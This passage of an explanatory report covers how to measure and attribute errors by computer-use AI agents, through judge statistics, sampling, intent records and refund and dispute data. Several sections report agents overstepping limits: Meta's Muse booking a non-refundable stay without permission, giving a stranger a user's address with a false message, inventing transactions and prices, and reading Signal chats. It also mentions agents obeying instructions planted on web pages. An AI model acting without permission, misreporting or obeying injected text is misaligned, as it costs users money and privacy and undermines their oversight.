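| 98.9% | 0.07% |
| 98.8% | Below zero |

A mistake about sensitivity matters less. Assuming 70% would give an error rate of 0.23%, and assuming 90% would give 0.18%.

When the formula gave a negative result, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, reported it as zero. That is arithmetically reasonable, since a rate can't be negative, but if a provider did the same without explanation, its agent would seem to make no mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula is also unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. This happens when a judge is little better than guessing.

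The provider has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from sessions that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged ten of 1,000 sessions that people had labelled as free of errors. The 95% interval for the error rate in the example would then run from zero to roughly 1%, even if the judge read a million more sessions. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would require about 38,000 labelled sessions without errors.

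The labelled set can contain a larger share of errors than ordinary use does, so a provider can add known errors to it to measure the judge's sensitivity. But the judge must be as accurate on the labelled sessions as on the rest. A specificity measured on benchmark runs may not hold for real grocery orders, and it may differ between orders and emails.

The formula does not help if a judge flags nothing. In a study of the coffee-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues found 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations that had all passed the automatic check. In a later count, the language model that scored the conversations had noted a possible bug in 125 of 220. These notes did not affect the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A provider that reports no flags should therefore explain what would have triggered one.

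Most of the defects the check missed involved several turns of a conversation, such as an item that appeared in the basket without the customer asking for it. A judge of computer-use agents would need to compare the basket before and after each step to catch such errors.

A more practical approach is to use the judge as a filter. In the example with 100,000 sessions, people could read all 1,158 flagged sessions and confirm the 160 errors. Dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives an estimate of 200 errors. This estimate depends on an accurate sensitivity figure but not on specificity. Auditors could check the sensitivity by reading unflagged sessions, but with only 40 errors among 98,842, they would have to read about 7,400 for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing the judge on sessions with known errors would take less work, but those errors must be as hard to spot as real ones.

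### Sampling by type of action

A simple random sample contains few of the actions that matter most. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic's classification suggests, a random sample of 3,000 would include only about 24 of them. Auditors can instead sort the committing actions by type, take a random sample from each type, and weight the results by how common each type is. For example, they might review 1,000 actions of each type.

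| Type of action | Actions taken | Actions reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| Purchases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 |
| Cancellations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **3,000** | **31** | **200** |

The estimated rate is 200 errors in 100,000 actions, or two per 1,000. The reviewed sample had 31 errors in 3,000 actions, or about ten per 1,000. This is about five times the estimated rate because the sample contains far more cancellations and purchases than ordinary use does.

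The equal split gives a good estimate for cancellations but a poor one for messages. Finding one error in 1,000 reviewed messages is consistent with anything from about two to 500 errors among all 90,000. If auditors cared only about the overall error rate, the best split of the 3,000 reviews in this example would be about 2,200 messages, 690 purchases and 110 cancellations. A provider more worried about expensive mistakes would want to review more than 690 purchases.

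Auditors can use the same method to look more closely at sessions with warning signs, such as two clicks on "Pay" or a user who takes over just after an order. To weight the results, they need to know how many sessions have each sign.

### What the user wanted but did not say

Suppose a user with two Marias in their address book asks an agent to email a payslip to Maria, and approves the agent's choice of Maria Lopez. If the user meant Maria Jensen, the trace is the same as if they had meant Maria Lopez, so neither a second auditor nor a better judge would find the error.

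The reasonable-user standard can also be wrong for a particular person. Rosset and colleagues assume, for example, that someone who wants a restaurant table doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses unless they say otherwise. That is probably true of most people, but a diner with a voucher for one site would lose money. Auditors can also see errors where there are none. An order for forty pizzas looks like a mistake unless the auditor knows the user was feeding an office.

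An intent record made before the agent acts would settle some of these cases if it were specific enough to identify the right Maria. For the rest, auditors have to ask the user. They should ask about a random selection of sessions, including some that looked correct, and withhold their own verdict until the user has said what they wanted.

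## Attributing an error to the agent, the user, the website or an attacker

If an agent emails a payslip to the wrong Maria, asking the user can establish that the error happened, but not why. The agent may have taken the first match without looking for a second, the user may have written only "Maria", or the mail service may have listed both contacts by first name alone. A provider needs to know the cause to fix the problem, and anyone comparing two agents needs to know how many of the errors came from the websites.

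### Four facts and one question

Reviewers start by writing down four facts, and leave blank any that they can't establish.

| Fact | Where to find it | In the oat milk order |
|---|---|---|
| What the user authorised | The instruction, any corrections or approvals, and the intent record if there is one | Two cartons, and no more than $90 in total |
| What the page showed | Screenshots or a saved copy of the page | A case of six, with the pack size in small print |
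| What the agent did | The trace | Set the quantity of that case to two |
| What the site recorded | The order history or the shop's email | Two cases, in an order totalling $84 |

An intent record is a record, made before the agent acts, of what the user authorised, such as the merchant, item and maximum price.

For each party, reviewers then ask whether it could reasonably have prevented the error. Without the limit to reasonable actions, reviewers would attribute every error partly to the user, who could always have done the shopping themselves. The agent should take account of what the page shows and follow the provider's confirmation policy. The user should mention anything a human helper would need to know, and read what a confirmation displays. The website should show prices, quantities and results accurately. For an attacker, reviewers need only ask whether a planted instruction or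 fake page led to the error.

In the oat milk order, the agent is a cause because reading the pack size would have prevented the error. The user is not a cause, because "Oat milk × 2" looked right. Most reviewers would probably not blame the shop either, because it stated the pack size, though it could have used larger print.

More than one party can cause the same error. For example, a shop might accept a payment but keep showing a loading spinner, and the agent might press "Pay" again without checking the order history. A change by either the shop or the agent would have prevented the second charge.

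A provider that can rebuild the page can test some of these questions by changing one thing, such as the label on the oat milk, and running the agent twenty times with each version. If the agent errs in twelve runs with the original label and in one with "12 cartons in total", the label had an effect. Reviewers still have to judge whether the shop should have written the label more clearly. In the hot tub tests by Zhou and colleagues, adding one sentence to the user's instruction prevented most of the harmful bookings. But the agent could read both the tub's temperature and the client's record, so the lack of that sentence doesn't excuse the agent's error.

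### Why one cause per error distorts the count

Suppose reviewers have examined 125 errors, with these invented results.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 40 |
| Agent and website | 30 |
| Agent and user | 20 |
| Website alone | 10 |
| Undetermined | 25 |

The user is never the only cause of an error, because an agent that does exactly what the user asked hasn't made an error under the definition used here.

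The agent contributed to 90 of the 100 errors with a known cause. If reviewers had to pick one cause per error, they could report that the agent caused 40% of them by blaming the other party in every shared case, or 90% by blaming the agent in those cases. A provider classifying its own agent's errors has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Reviewers can avoid this choice by counting every contributing cause, though the totals (90 for the agent, 40 for websites and 20 for users) then add up to more than 100.

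The 25 undetermined errors are unlikely to be a random sample, so reviewers should not drop them or divide them in the same proportions as the rest. With them included, the agent contributed to between 90 and 115 of the 125 errors, or 72% to 92%.

When an agent obeys an instruction planted on a page, both the attacker and the agent caused the error, because a more careful agent would have ignored the instruction. The instruction may be invisible in a screenshot, so reviewers need a copy of the page's code. Payment firms may classify these cases differently. American Express would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud instead of agent error, according to Musat (2026), a news editor at the payments publication The Paypers. American Express's count of agent errors would then leave out many cases that involve an attacker.

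Legal responsibility for an error is separate from its cause. US law may presume that a user who gave an agent their payment details authorised its purchases. That presumption helps decide who pays, but it is not evidence of what went wrong.

### The speaking slot in Davos

The case of Sebastian Heyneman, the founder whose agent got him a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos, is hard to code. CBS News, which took the story from the New York Times, reports that he used an agent from Tasklet, a company that automates routine business tasks, but doesn't say whether the agent worked through a screen. A strict count of errors by computer-use agents might therefore exclude the case.

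The published account leaves large gaps in all four facts. Heyneman authorised the agent to secure a speaking opportunity, but CBS News doesn't quote his instruction or say whether it mentioned money. The fee may have appeared on a web page, in an email or in a contract, and the agent may have seen it early or late. The agent "succeeded" in getting the slot, which could mean it accepted a binding agreement or only obtained an offer. The organiser's records, which would settle this, aren't public.

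Andrew Lee, Tasklet's founder, told CBS News that conflicting instructions in a user's prompt can cause such problems. The article doesn't say what the conflict was in this case, or whether Lee had looked at Heyneman's prompt. If the prompt said to get a slot "whatever it takes" and also to keep costs down, a clearer one would have prevented the error, so Heyneman would be a cause. The agent would be one too, because it could have noticed the conflict and asked him before agreeing to $30,000. Lee's explanation therefore doesn't clear the agent, and it comes from the agent's maker.

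There would be no error to attribute if Heyneman had knowingly accepted a fee of that size, or if the agent had brought him an offer without committing him to anything. The organiser would be a cause of the error if it had hidden the fee until after the booking.

On the public evidence, a reviewer could record the agent as a probable cause and the user and organiser as undetermined. Nothing in the account suggests an attacker. The prompt, the first message or page that mentioned the fee, and the agent's reply would resolve most of the uncertainty. Tasklet presumably has, or once had, all three.

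### What a website knows about an agent

A website has the best record of what it sold, but that record often doesn't show who placed the order, because the agent uses the customer's account and sometimes the customer's browser. If the customer was also shopping in another tab, the record doesn't show which of them changed the quantity.

Signed identification lets an agent identify itself in a way that other software can't easily fake. The provider creates two matching cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time. The site, or a security company working for it, checks the signature against the published key. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone with the provider's private key, and nobody altered the signed parts on the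 way. A short expiry time makes a copied signature harder to reuse.

Merchants' bot detection can block legitimate agents by mistake, so Visa (2025) wants its Trusted Agent Protocol to let approved agents identify themselves. Visa based the protocol on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests, and aligned it with Web Bot Auth, which applies such signatures to bots. According to Digital Transactions, Visa is working with bot-management companies to help sites recognise these agents, and the payment processor Nuvei supports the protocol. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, is developing a similar system with several payment companies.

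Adoption in 2026 was still uneven. When American Express launched its developer kit in April, it had not finished its specification for registering agents. Support from a payment company doesn't mean a particular shop checks signatures or saves the result with each order.

Some providers may prefer not to identify their agents, because a company that recognises an agent can turn it away. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bank blocks agents from shopping with card numbers that customers have given them. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup with customers' permission. The payment company Stripe uses a one-time virtual card to get agents' purchases through. A card issued only to agents would identify an order as an agent's, but merchants say Stripe's card is classed as commercial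 and costs them more to accept.

A valid signature is weak evidence of what caused a mistake. It could show that both presses of "Pay" came from the agent's browser, which would rule out the user pressing it again on another device, but not whether the agent misread "two cartons" or the user had asked for two cases. An agent still produces valid signatures after obeying a planted instruction. If the user takes over a cloud browser, its software may keep signing, and the site would then attribute the user's clicks to the agent. An unsigned order may come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign.

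### Intent Intelligence, step by step

The website can't supply the user's instruction, so some payment companies are trying to record it themselves. American Express published a framework for this, called Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026, according to ABC Money. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes the process, which has five steps if the customer's approval counts as a separate one:

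1. Software captures the customer's instructions and limits, such as the merchant, the maximum budget and other preferences.
2. The customer proves their identity and approves the captured version.
3. The system creates an Intent ID, which identifies that set of instructions, and a Proof of Intent Token, which represents its main limits.
4. The token is exchanged for a digital payment credential, which the agent uses at checkout in place of the card number and which is valid only within the approved limits.
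5. American Express and others can use the Intent ID and token in later checks, including payment approval, fraud prevention and disputes.

Before issuing the credential, the system checks that the intent is still valid and its conditions are met, as American Express' *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions* (2026) explains. For example, a customer could set an expiry date, allow a purchase only when an item is back in stock, or have the agent buy travel insurance only after booking the flights, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026).

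Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) gives an example from Hannah Bozian, a vice-president at American Express. A customer asks for white Nike shoes in size 9, and the agent mistakenly sends the order to Adidas. The framework described in the article would block the purchase.

It might not stop the agent from ordering the wrong size from Nike, because card payments usually don't list the items. American Express plans to collect basket details through a separate service, Cart Context, whose specification was also unfinished in April. The oat milk order would pass the merchant and price checks, since it came from the right shop and cost less than $90. Even a check of the basket could miss the problem if the shop recorded the items only as "Oat milk × 2".

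As with any confirmation, the user may approve the record in step 2 without noticing a mistake. Suppose a user asks for a refundable hotel room under $200, the agent captures only "hotel room under $200", and the user approves it. A non-refundable booking would then match the record, and the agent would appear to have done what it was told. American Express says the framework works whichever party captures the intent, so the agent's own provider could write the record. Reviewers should therefore keep the user's original words beside the approved version.

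Nobody yet knows how often such a record would settle a real dispute. American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations at publication. The company also said it had seen no rise in disputes linked to agents' purchases, but this is weak evidence that agents seldom err, because few people buy this way so far and those who receive the wrong item may just return it.

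### Who can claim for an agent's error

American Express plans to use approved intents to decide claims under its Agent Purchase Protection, which it announced in April 2026. As of October, it was still describing the protection as something it would offer "in the future". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out provisional terms:

- The protection applies to US credit cards issued by American Express.
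- The agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the intent that the customer approved.
- The customer must first start a return with the merchant, where that is possible.
- Eligible claims cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused.
- American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, for example because the customer asked for the "best" or a "really nice" item.

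American Express told Musat that, when it has the approved intent, it can identify whether the agent caused a mistake. It also said it would protect merchants from having to refund charges caused by an agent's error. The first claim is plausible when the agent has gone over budget or used the wrong shop. In other cases, a departure from the approved intent suggests that the agent was at fault, but a match doesn't rule that out, as the hotel room example shows.

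The return requirement will probably keep many errors out of the claims data, because a customer who gets a full refund from the shop may have nothing left to claim. Excluding subjective wishes could remove others.

Ordinary shopping requests often mix requirements that are easy to check with others that aren't. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce*, a guide for developers, includes a request for men's black running shoes in size 10.5 for no more than $150 that are "rated positively". Anyone can check the colour, size and price, but "rated positively" depends on whose ratings count and how high they must be. An agent could ask the user to replace it with a requirement that can be checked, such as at least four stars on the shop's own site.

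When the user hasn't done that, reviewers can still apply the reasonable-user standard. If most buyers had given the shoes one star, the agent would have made an error by buying them, even if American Express refused the claim.

### The merchant's terms and Visa's records

The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard overseen by Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, covers the terms of a sale, such as a shop's returns policy. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the agent retrieves the terms before it commits to the purchase and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document. Changing even one word would change the code. The fingerprint is stored with the payment and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later prove which version applied.

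The protocol also has a simpler level, *Level 1*, that doesn't use a fingerprint. The agent finds the terms at a known web address, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent. If the shop later changes the page, the customer can't prove what the original terms were. The draft Legal Context Protocol specification acknowledges that this favours whichever side kept better records, usually the larger one.

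For the hotel booking, a fingerprint could prove that the terms included the word "non-refundable" when the agent accepted them. That would help show that the hotel hadn't hidden the condition, but not whether the user had asked for a refundable room or had seen the terms.

Visa released its framework for payments by agents on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to a legal alert on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, companies that let users place orders through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it, and keep records of the instruction and the transaction.

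| | Intent Intelligence | Legal Context Protocol | Visa's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | What the customer approved | The terms of the sale | The user's instruction and the transaction details |
| Can it stop a purchase? | Yes | No | Yes, through the required limits |
| Status | Published, with no live integrations in October 2026 | Voluntary | Compulsory for companies that offer such payments on Visa's network |

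Accounts differ on whether the Legal Context Protocol can stop a purchase. PYMNTS reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The American Arbitration Association, which is a better source because it is one of the protocol's stewards, says the protocol doesn't block or delay a deal. Software that uses the protocol could still hold purchases for approval.

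The records could be used together. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix B* presents its standard as the merchant's side of an agreement, and systems such as Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* as the consumer's side. Under Visa's requirements, the company offering the agent keeps the evidence about its own agent's mistakes, which is a drawback for an independent reviewer.

### What the records leave open

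With all these records, a reviewer could usually tell whether the agent used an approved shop and stayed within budget. If the user had specified an exact item and the basket details were complete, the reviewer could also tell whether the agent bought the right one.

Most requests leave a lot unsaid. PYMNTS points out that someone who asks for a holiday under $3,000 has approved a budget, but the agent may still choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare and add insurance. The legal alert on Mondaq gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves the passenger only an hour to clear customs and check their bags in again.

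Suppose an agent books a connection that the user will probably miss. A record of the user's intent wouldn't include the connection, because the user hadn't thought of it. The booking is still an error under the reasonable-user standard, since almost nobody would want it. Reviewers would record the agent as a cause, and might add the booking site if it sold the connection without a warning. The standard is less useful for matters of taste. If a user asks for a nice lamp and dislikes the one that arrives, reviewers usually can't say that the agent was wrong.

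Payment records also miss errors that involve no payment. Of the five more serious errors in OpenAI's Operator test, only the wrong food delivery item was part of a purchase, so no card company would have had a record of the other four.

Providers can keep intent records for such tasks themselves. For an email, the record could contain the recipient's full address and the name of the attachment, saved before the agent opens the mailbox. For a form, it could list the answers the user supplied, so a reviewer could see which answers the agent made up. Tone is harder to specify in advance. If an agent sends a client a curt reply that the user would never have written, the reviewer will probably have to ask the user what they wanted it to say.

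## Tracking refunds, cancellations, disputes and complaints after the action

In the grocery example, the user finds the extra oat milk on Thursday, after the agent's session has ended. They lose ten minutes if the shop gives a refund, or the price of ten cartons if it doesn't, and the provider may never hear about the mistake. Someone has to track refunds, cancellations, disputes and complaints to learn how much harm an error caused, and often to learn that it happened at all.

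### Who can undo an action, and until when

| Action | Who can reverse it | Until when | Likely cost | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The shop | Often free until the shop packs the order, then until the return period ends | Return postage, or the full price of food | A delivery fee, or a present that came too late |
| Booking | The hotel, airline or host | The cancellation deadline, if there is one | Anything from nothing to the full price | A higher price for the right dates |
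| Message | The sender, for a few seconds in some mail services | Until it reaches the recipient | An apology | Whatever the recipient now knows |
| Form | The organisation that received it | Until it acts on the form | A phone call or a new application | Both versions on file |
| Deletion | The user or the service | Until the service empties the trash or replaces its backup | Time spent restoring files | The loss of changes made since the backup |

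These arrangements are typical, but sites differ. A provider should save the cancellation deadline and returns policy that applied when the agent acted, because the site may change them before a reviewer looks.

Messages are usually the hardest to undo. Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, which relays an Associated Press story, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse gave a buyer Robb's address, agreed to a pickup and sent a message from his account confirming that he was at home, when he wasn't. The buyer, a stranger, turned up at night, less than 24 hours into the experiment.

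Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected the agent to his account, but he expected it to ask before accepting an offer or sharing personal details. He has since restricted its access, but the buyer still knows where he lives.

### Refunds and full repair

A refund returns what the user paid. A full repair leaves them as well off as if the agent had made no mistake. Suppose an agent books a $300 flight for the wrong day. The airline refunds the $300, but the right flight, which also cost $300 at the time, now costs $420. The user has a full refund and is still $120 worse off. For errors that involve money, reviewers can calculate

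remaining loss = amount paid − refund + cost of returning it + extra cost of getting the right thing.

If the user keeps the wrong item, reviewers should subtract its value to the user, which may be very little for ten cartons of oat milk.

Many UK retailers now charge return fees, according to Downes's article for the consumer organisation Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. Mastercard treats it as an open question whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay for the return when an agent buys the wrong item.

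An error should still count after a refund, because the user had to notice the problem and ask for their money back. Otherwise, a provider could lower its published error rate by refunding people faster. The number of refunds is also a poor substitute for an error count. It includes refunds the agent didn't cause, such as for spinach that was out of stock, and misses errors that involved no payment, such as an email sent to the wrong person.

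### The EU right to withdraw

Under Article 9 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU), someone who buys goods online from a business can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer normally pays to return the goods. A shopper whose agent ordered the wrong shoes can therefore get a refund even if the shop made no mistake.

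The exceptions in Article 16 include car rental for specific dates, food that spoils quickly, and accommodation for specific dates unless it is for use as a residence. If an agent books the wrong hotel nights at a non-refundable rate, the user therefore has no 14-day right, even if they notice a minute later, and depends on the hotel's own terms. The right also doesn't apply when the seller is a private person, as some holiday hosts are.

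Returns made under the right to withdraw are unhelpful for counting errors. The buyer doesn't have to give a reason, so the shop may record only that the item was returned.

### Errors that come to light late

If an agent sends a payslip to the wrong Maria, she may reply within minutes. Users usually discover a wrong item when it is delivered and an unexpected charge when they check their bank statement. The charge can take days to appear. Under the debit card agreement of the US retailer Target, for example, a debit may go through several business days after the transaction. If an agent books a dentist appointment for the wrong day, the user may not find out until they arrive two months later.

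The next table tracks 10,000 committing actions that an agent took on one day. The figures are invented, and 100 of the actions turn out to be errors.

| Time since the action | Errors found so far | Errors per 1,000 actions | What has usually happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 | 2.2 | Wrong recipients have replied |
| 7 days | 45 | 4.5 | Deliveries have arrived |
| 30 days | 75 | 7.5 | Card statements have come out |
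| 90 days | 92 | 9.2 | Most trips and appointments have taken place |
| 180 days | 100 | 10.0 | Subscriptions have renewed |

An error rate calculated after one week would miss more than half of the errors. A 30-day cutoff, which is reasonable for groceries, would still miss a quarter. For bookings, it makes more sense to track each one until shortly after the date of the trip or appointment.

Late discovery can also make an agent appear to improve. Suppose its use doubles every month while its error rate stays the same. On 7 December, the provider has these counts:

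| Month of the action | Actions | Errors found within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 10,000 | 45 | 75 | 92 |
| September | 20,000 | 90 | 150 | Too early |
| October | 40,000 | 180 | 300 | Too early |
| November | 80,000 | 360 | Too early | Too early |

If the provider used the latest figure in each row, it would report 9.2 errors per 1,000 actions for August and 4.5 for November, and the agent would seem to have halved its error rate in three months. Pooling the latest figures from every row gives 902 errors in 150,000 actions, or 6.0 per 1,000, which is well below the eventual 10. The provider should instead compare months at the same age. At seven days, all four months have a rate of 4.5, so the error rate has not changed.

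To produce such a table, the provider needs the dates when the agent acted and when someone noticed the error. It should also record the date of any refund or other settlement. When a user closes their account or stops answering, the provider should mark their later outcomes as unknown, because counting them as error-free would artificially lower the error rate.

### Errors missing from payment disputes

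An American who disputes an agent's mistaken purchase may find that the payment counts as authorised, according to Mondaq's legal alert. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, presumes that an agent's transfers are authorised if the consumer gave it the credentials to make payments, even when it does something the consumer didn't intend. Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The alert argues that this could include an agent that exceeded its instructions.

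It is uncertain how far these readings would hold up. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, courts had yet to apply the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. But if a bank follows these readings, it may reject a dispute over the wrong shoes, and the purchase then won't appear in its count of unauthorised payments.

Credit card holders can also dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The card issuer investigates and may credit the account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. According to the legal alert, some customers are likely to dispute a charge simply because they dislike what the agent chose. A count of these disputes would therefore include cases of regret and late delivery as well as agent errors.

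Merchants also have a reason to settle before a customer contacts the card company, because those with too many chargebacks (payments that a card issuer reverses) risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor. If a shop refunds an agent's mistaken purchase before the customer disputes it, the error doesn't appear in the dispute figures.

In the UK, it is not yet clear whether Section 75, a legal protection for credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, covers something bought within an AI platform. Downes reports the same doubt about chargebacks.

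### Target's terms

Under Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), updated on 22 March, purchases by an AI agent that the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you". The customer must review what the agent does and promptly report anything outside the permissions they approved. ConductAtlas' *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that this duty was still in Target's terms on 8 August.

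Target's terms leave some room for disputes. The company will consider the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorisation, any account protections and the law. A customer would have a good argument if the agent placed an order when it had permission only to fill a basket, but a weaker one if it had permission to place orders and bought twelve cartons of oat milk instead of two.

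This section of Target's terms applies only to agents that both the customer and Target have approved. Target prohibits all others, which would include most computer-use agents that simply sign in through a browser. Customers who use a prohibited agent are probably still responsible for what it does, because under another clause they accept responsibility for everything that happens under their account or password.

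Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that a Target spokesperson told Business Insider customers can still return or exchange products bought through Google's Gemini under the ordinary policy. So a customer may get a refund for an agent's mistake while Target records the mistake as an ordinary return.

As with Walmart's Agent Profiles, Target could compare return rates for purchases made by agents and by people. A higher rate for agents would be a warning sign, though people may also use agents to buy different kinds of products. The comparison would miss errors when customers keep the wrong item because returning it is too much trouble, and those errors may not appear in any company's records.

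### The American Express statement on disputes

American Express said disputes over agents' purchases had not risen, according to a second-hand report in Inc. Russia that gave no figures. Payments Dive noted that few consumers were completing such purchases, so the volume was probably low.

When agents make few purchases, even a very high dispute rate among them could go unnoticed in the overall total. Suppose a card company's customers make ten million purchases a month and dispute 10,000 of them, or 0.1%. They make another 2,000 purchases through agents and dispute 1% of those, ten times the usual rate. That adds 20 disputes. Chance alone typically moves a monthly total of 10,000 up or down by about 100, so the company couldn't detect the extra 20 from the total.

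Problems with agents' purchases would stand out if the company could count those purchases separately, but it often can't when an agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout page. Even a separate count provides little evidence while the number of purchases is small. If customers disputed none of the first 300 agent purchases, the true dispute rate could still be as high as 1%. If only one wrong purchase in 20 leads to a dispute, the error rate could then be as high as 20%.

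Disputes could fall as agents spread, even if agent errors rise. An American Express spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's developer kit would reduce disputes because only verified agents receive payment credentials and cardholders must first prove their identity. These checks should reduce fraud, but they wouldn't stop a verified agent from ordering the wrong size for a genuine customer.

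A single card company's dispute figures also depend on its policy towards agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from using its customers' card numbers, so it should see few disputes caused by agents, however often they make mistakes elsewhere.

### What Meta's employees reported about Muse

Reuters found a different kind of evidence in posts by Meta employees who had been using Muse and reporting problems to the team that builds it. The investigation came out on 18 November 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, and The Straits Times ran the full text as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

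Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts describing unwanted actions by Muse. One employee reported that the agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others described transactions that never happened and made-up prices for products people did buy, which cost them money. Muse also signed an employee's dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026), which cites Ars Technica.

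One employee reported that during a chat about the weather and tides for fishing, Muse gave him the balances of a Capital One account and a Charles Schwab account. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Reuters could not establish whether they were real. Another employee reported getting a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she did not remember connecting.

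Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that the model had hallucinated many of the messages that seemed to come from other accounts, and that Meta had already dealt with the problem. In early November, a member of the team behind Muse had given employees a similar explanation, saying that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions and that it appeared to invent messages in response.

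This may well explain the bank balances, but it doesn't explain a booking or an insurance policy. There is also some reason for caution about the fix, because the post about the bank balances dates from November. In late September, a member of the same team had publicly described a similar problem as a temporary glitch, resolved the day it arose.

The three tests for a consequential error give mixed results.

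| Report | How a reviewer could code it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb stay booked without permission | Action without required permission, if the employee lost money | The instruction, and whether the employee used the stay or got a refund |
| Transactions that never happened | Invented transaction, if someone relied on the report and lost by it | The account history and what the user did next |
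| Invented prices for real purchases | Consequential error; the class depends on when Muse gave the price | The order and the messages around it |
| Dog insurance at $888 a month | Wrong item | The instruction and the policy |
| Unfamiliar bank balances | Cannot tell | Whether the accounts exist and whose they are |
| Reminder about a Signal message | Not a consequential error, because there was no committing action | Nothing further |

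The last row falls outside the definition because the agent changed nothing and contacted nobody else. Reading private messages without the user's knowledge can still be a serious privacy problem, and it belongs in a separate count.

The evidence for the Signal report is also the strongest. Reuters repeated the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop using permissions from its initial setup, but the same requests failed on an iPhone. The public evidence for the Airbnb booking is one employee's report, which is plausible, but the employee may have forgotten an approval or an earlier instruction.

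If the report is accurate, it matters because users expect to be asked first. Meta says Muse needs approval before significant actions such as purchases, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper*, an article on the agent's UK launch. TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* is less definite, saying that purchases and messages "can require your approval". Robb's "always allow" setting is one way an action can go ahead without approval.

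### Why 10 million downloads are not a denominator

People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times when Reuters published its story. Dividing the two dozen posts by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because the posts came from Meta employees, who make up a tiny share of those who downloaded the app. Employees also have access to different versions of Muse from the public, as Meta told Ars Technica, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*.

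Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Some people who download the app never set up an account. About a quarter of those who set one up return each day, and one might send fifty messages while another only asks about the weather. In the UK, people can also use Muse through WhatsApp or a website without downloading the app.

Calculating an error rate from the posts requires the number of committing actions that Muse took for the employees who could have posted. Suppose ten of the posts describe consequential errors. The rate would be at least 0.5 per 1,000 committing actions if Muse had taken 20,000 for those employees, and at least 5 per 1,000 if it had taken 2,000. These are minimums because Reuters may not have seen every post, and employees surely didn't report every error.

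The employees' posts, like the Reddit posts about other agents, show that certain kinds of error occur, but not how often. No one can check Meta's description of the incidents as "isolated" without knowing that frequency.

### Complaints to regulators

After the Reuters story, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, opened a multistate investigation of Meta's AI agent, Muse. The investigation follows reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reported that Meta has 30 days to respond to a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information.

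An investigation could lead to better data than complaints do, because a regulator can ask a provider for records of its committing actions, refunds and internal errors over the same period. It is unclear whether the states will ask for any of these, since they are concerned with privacy rather than wrong purchases.

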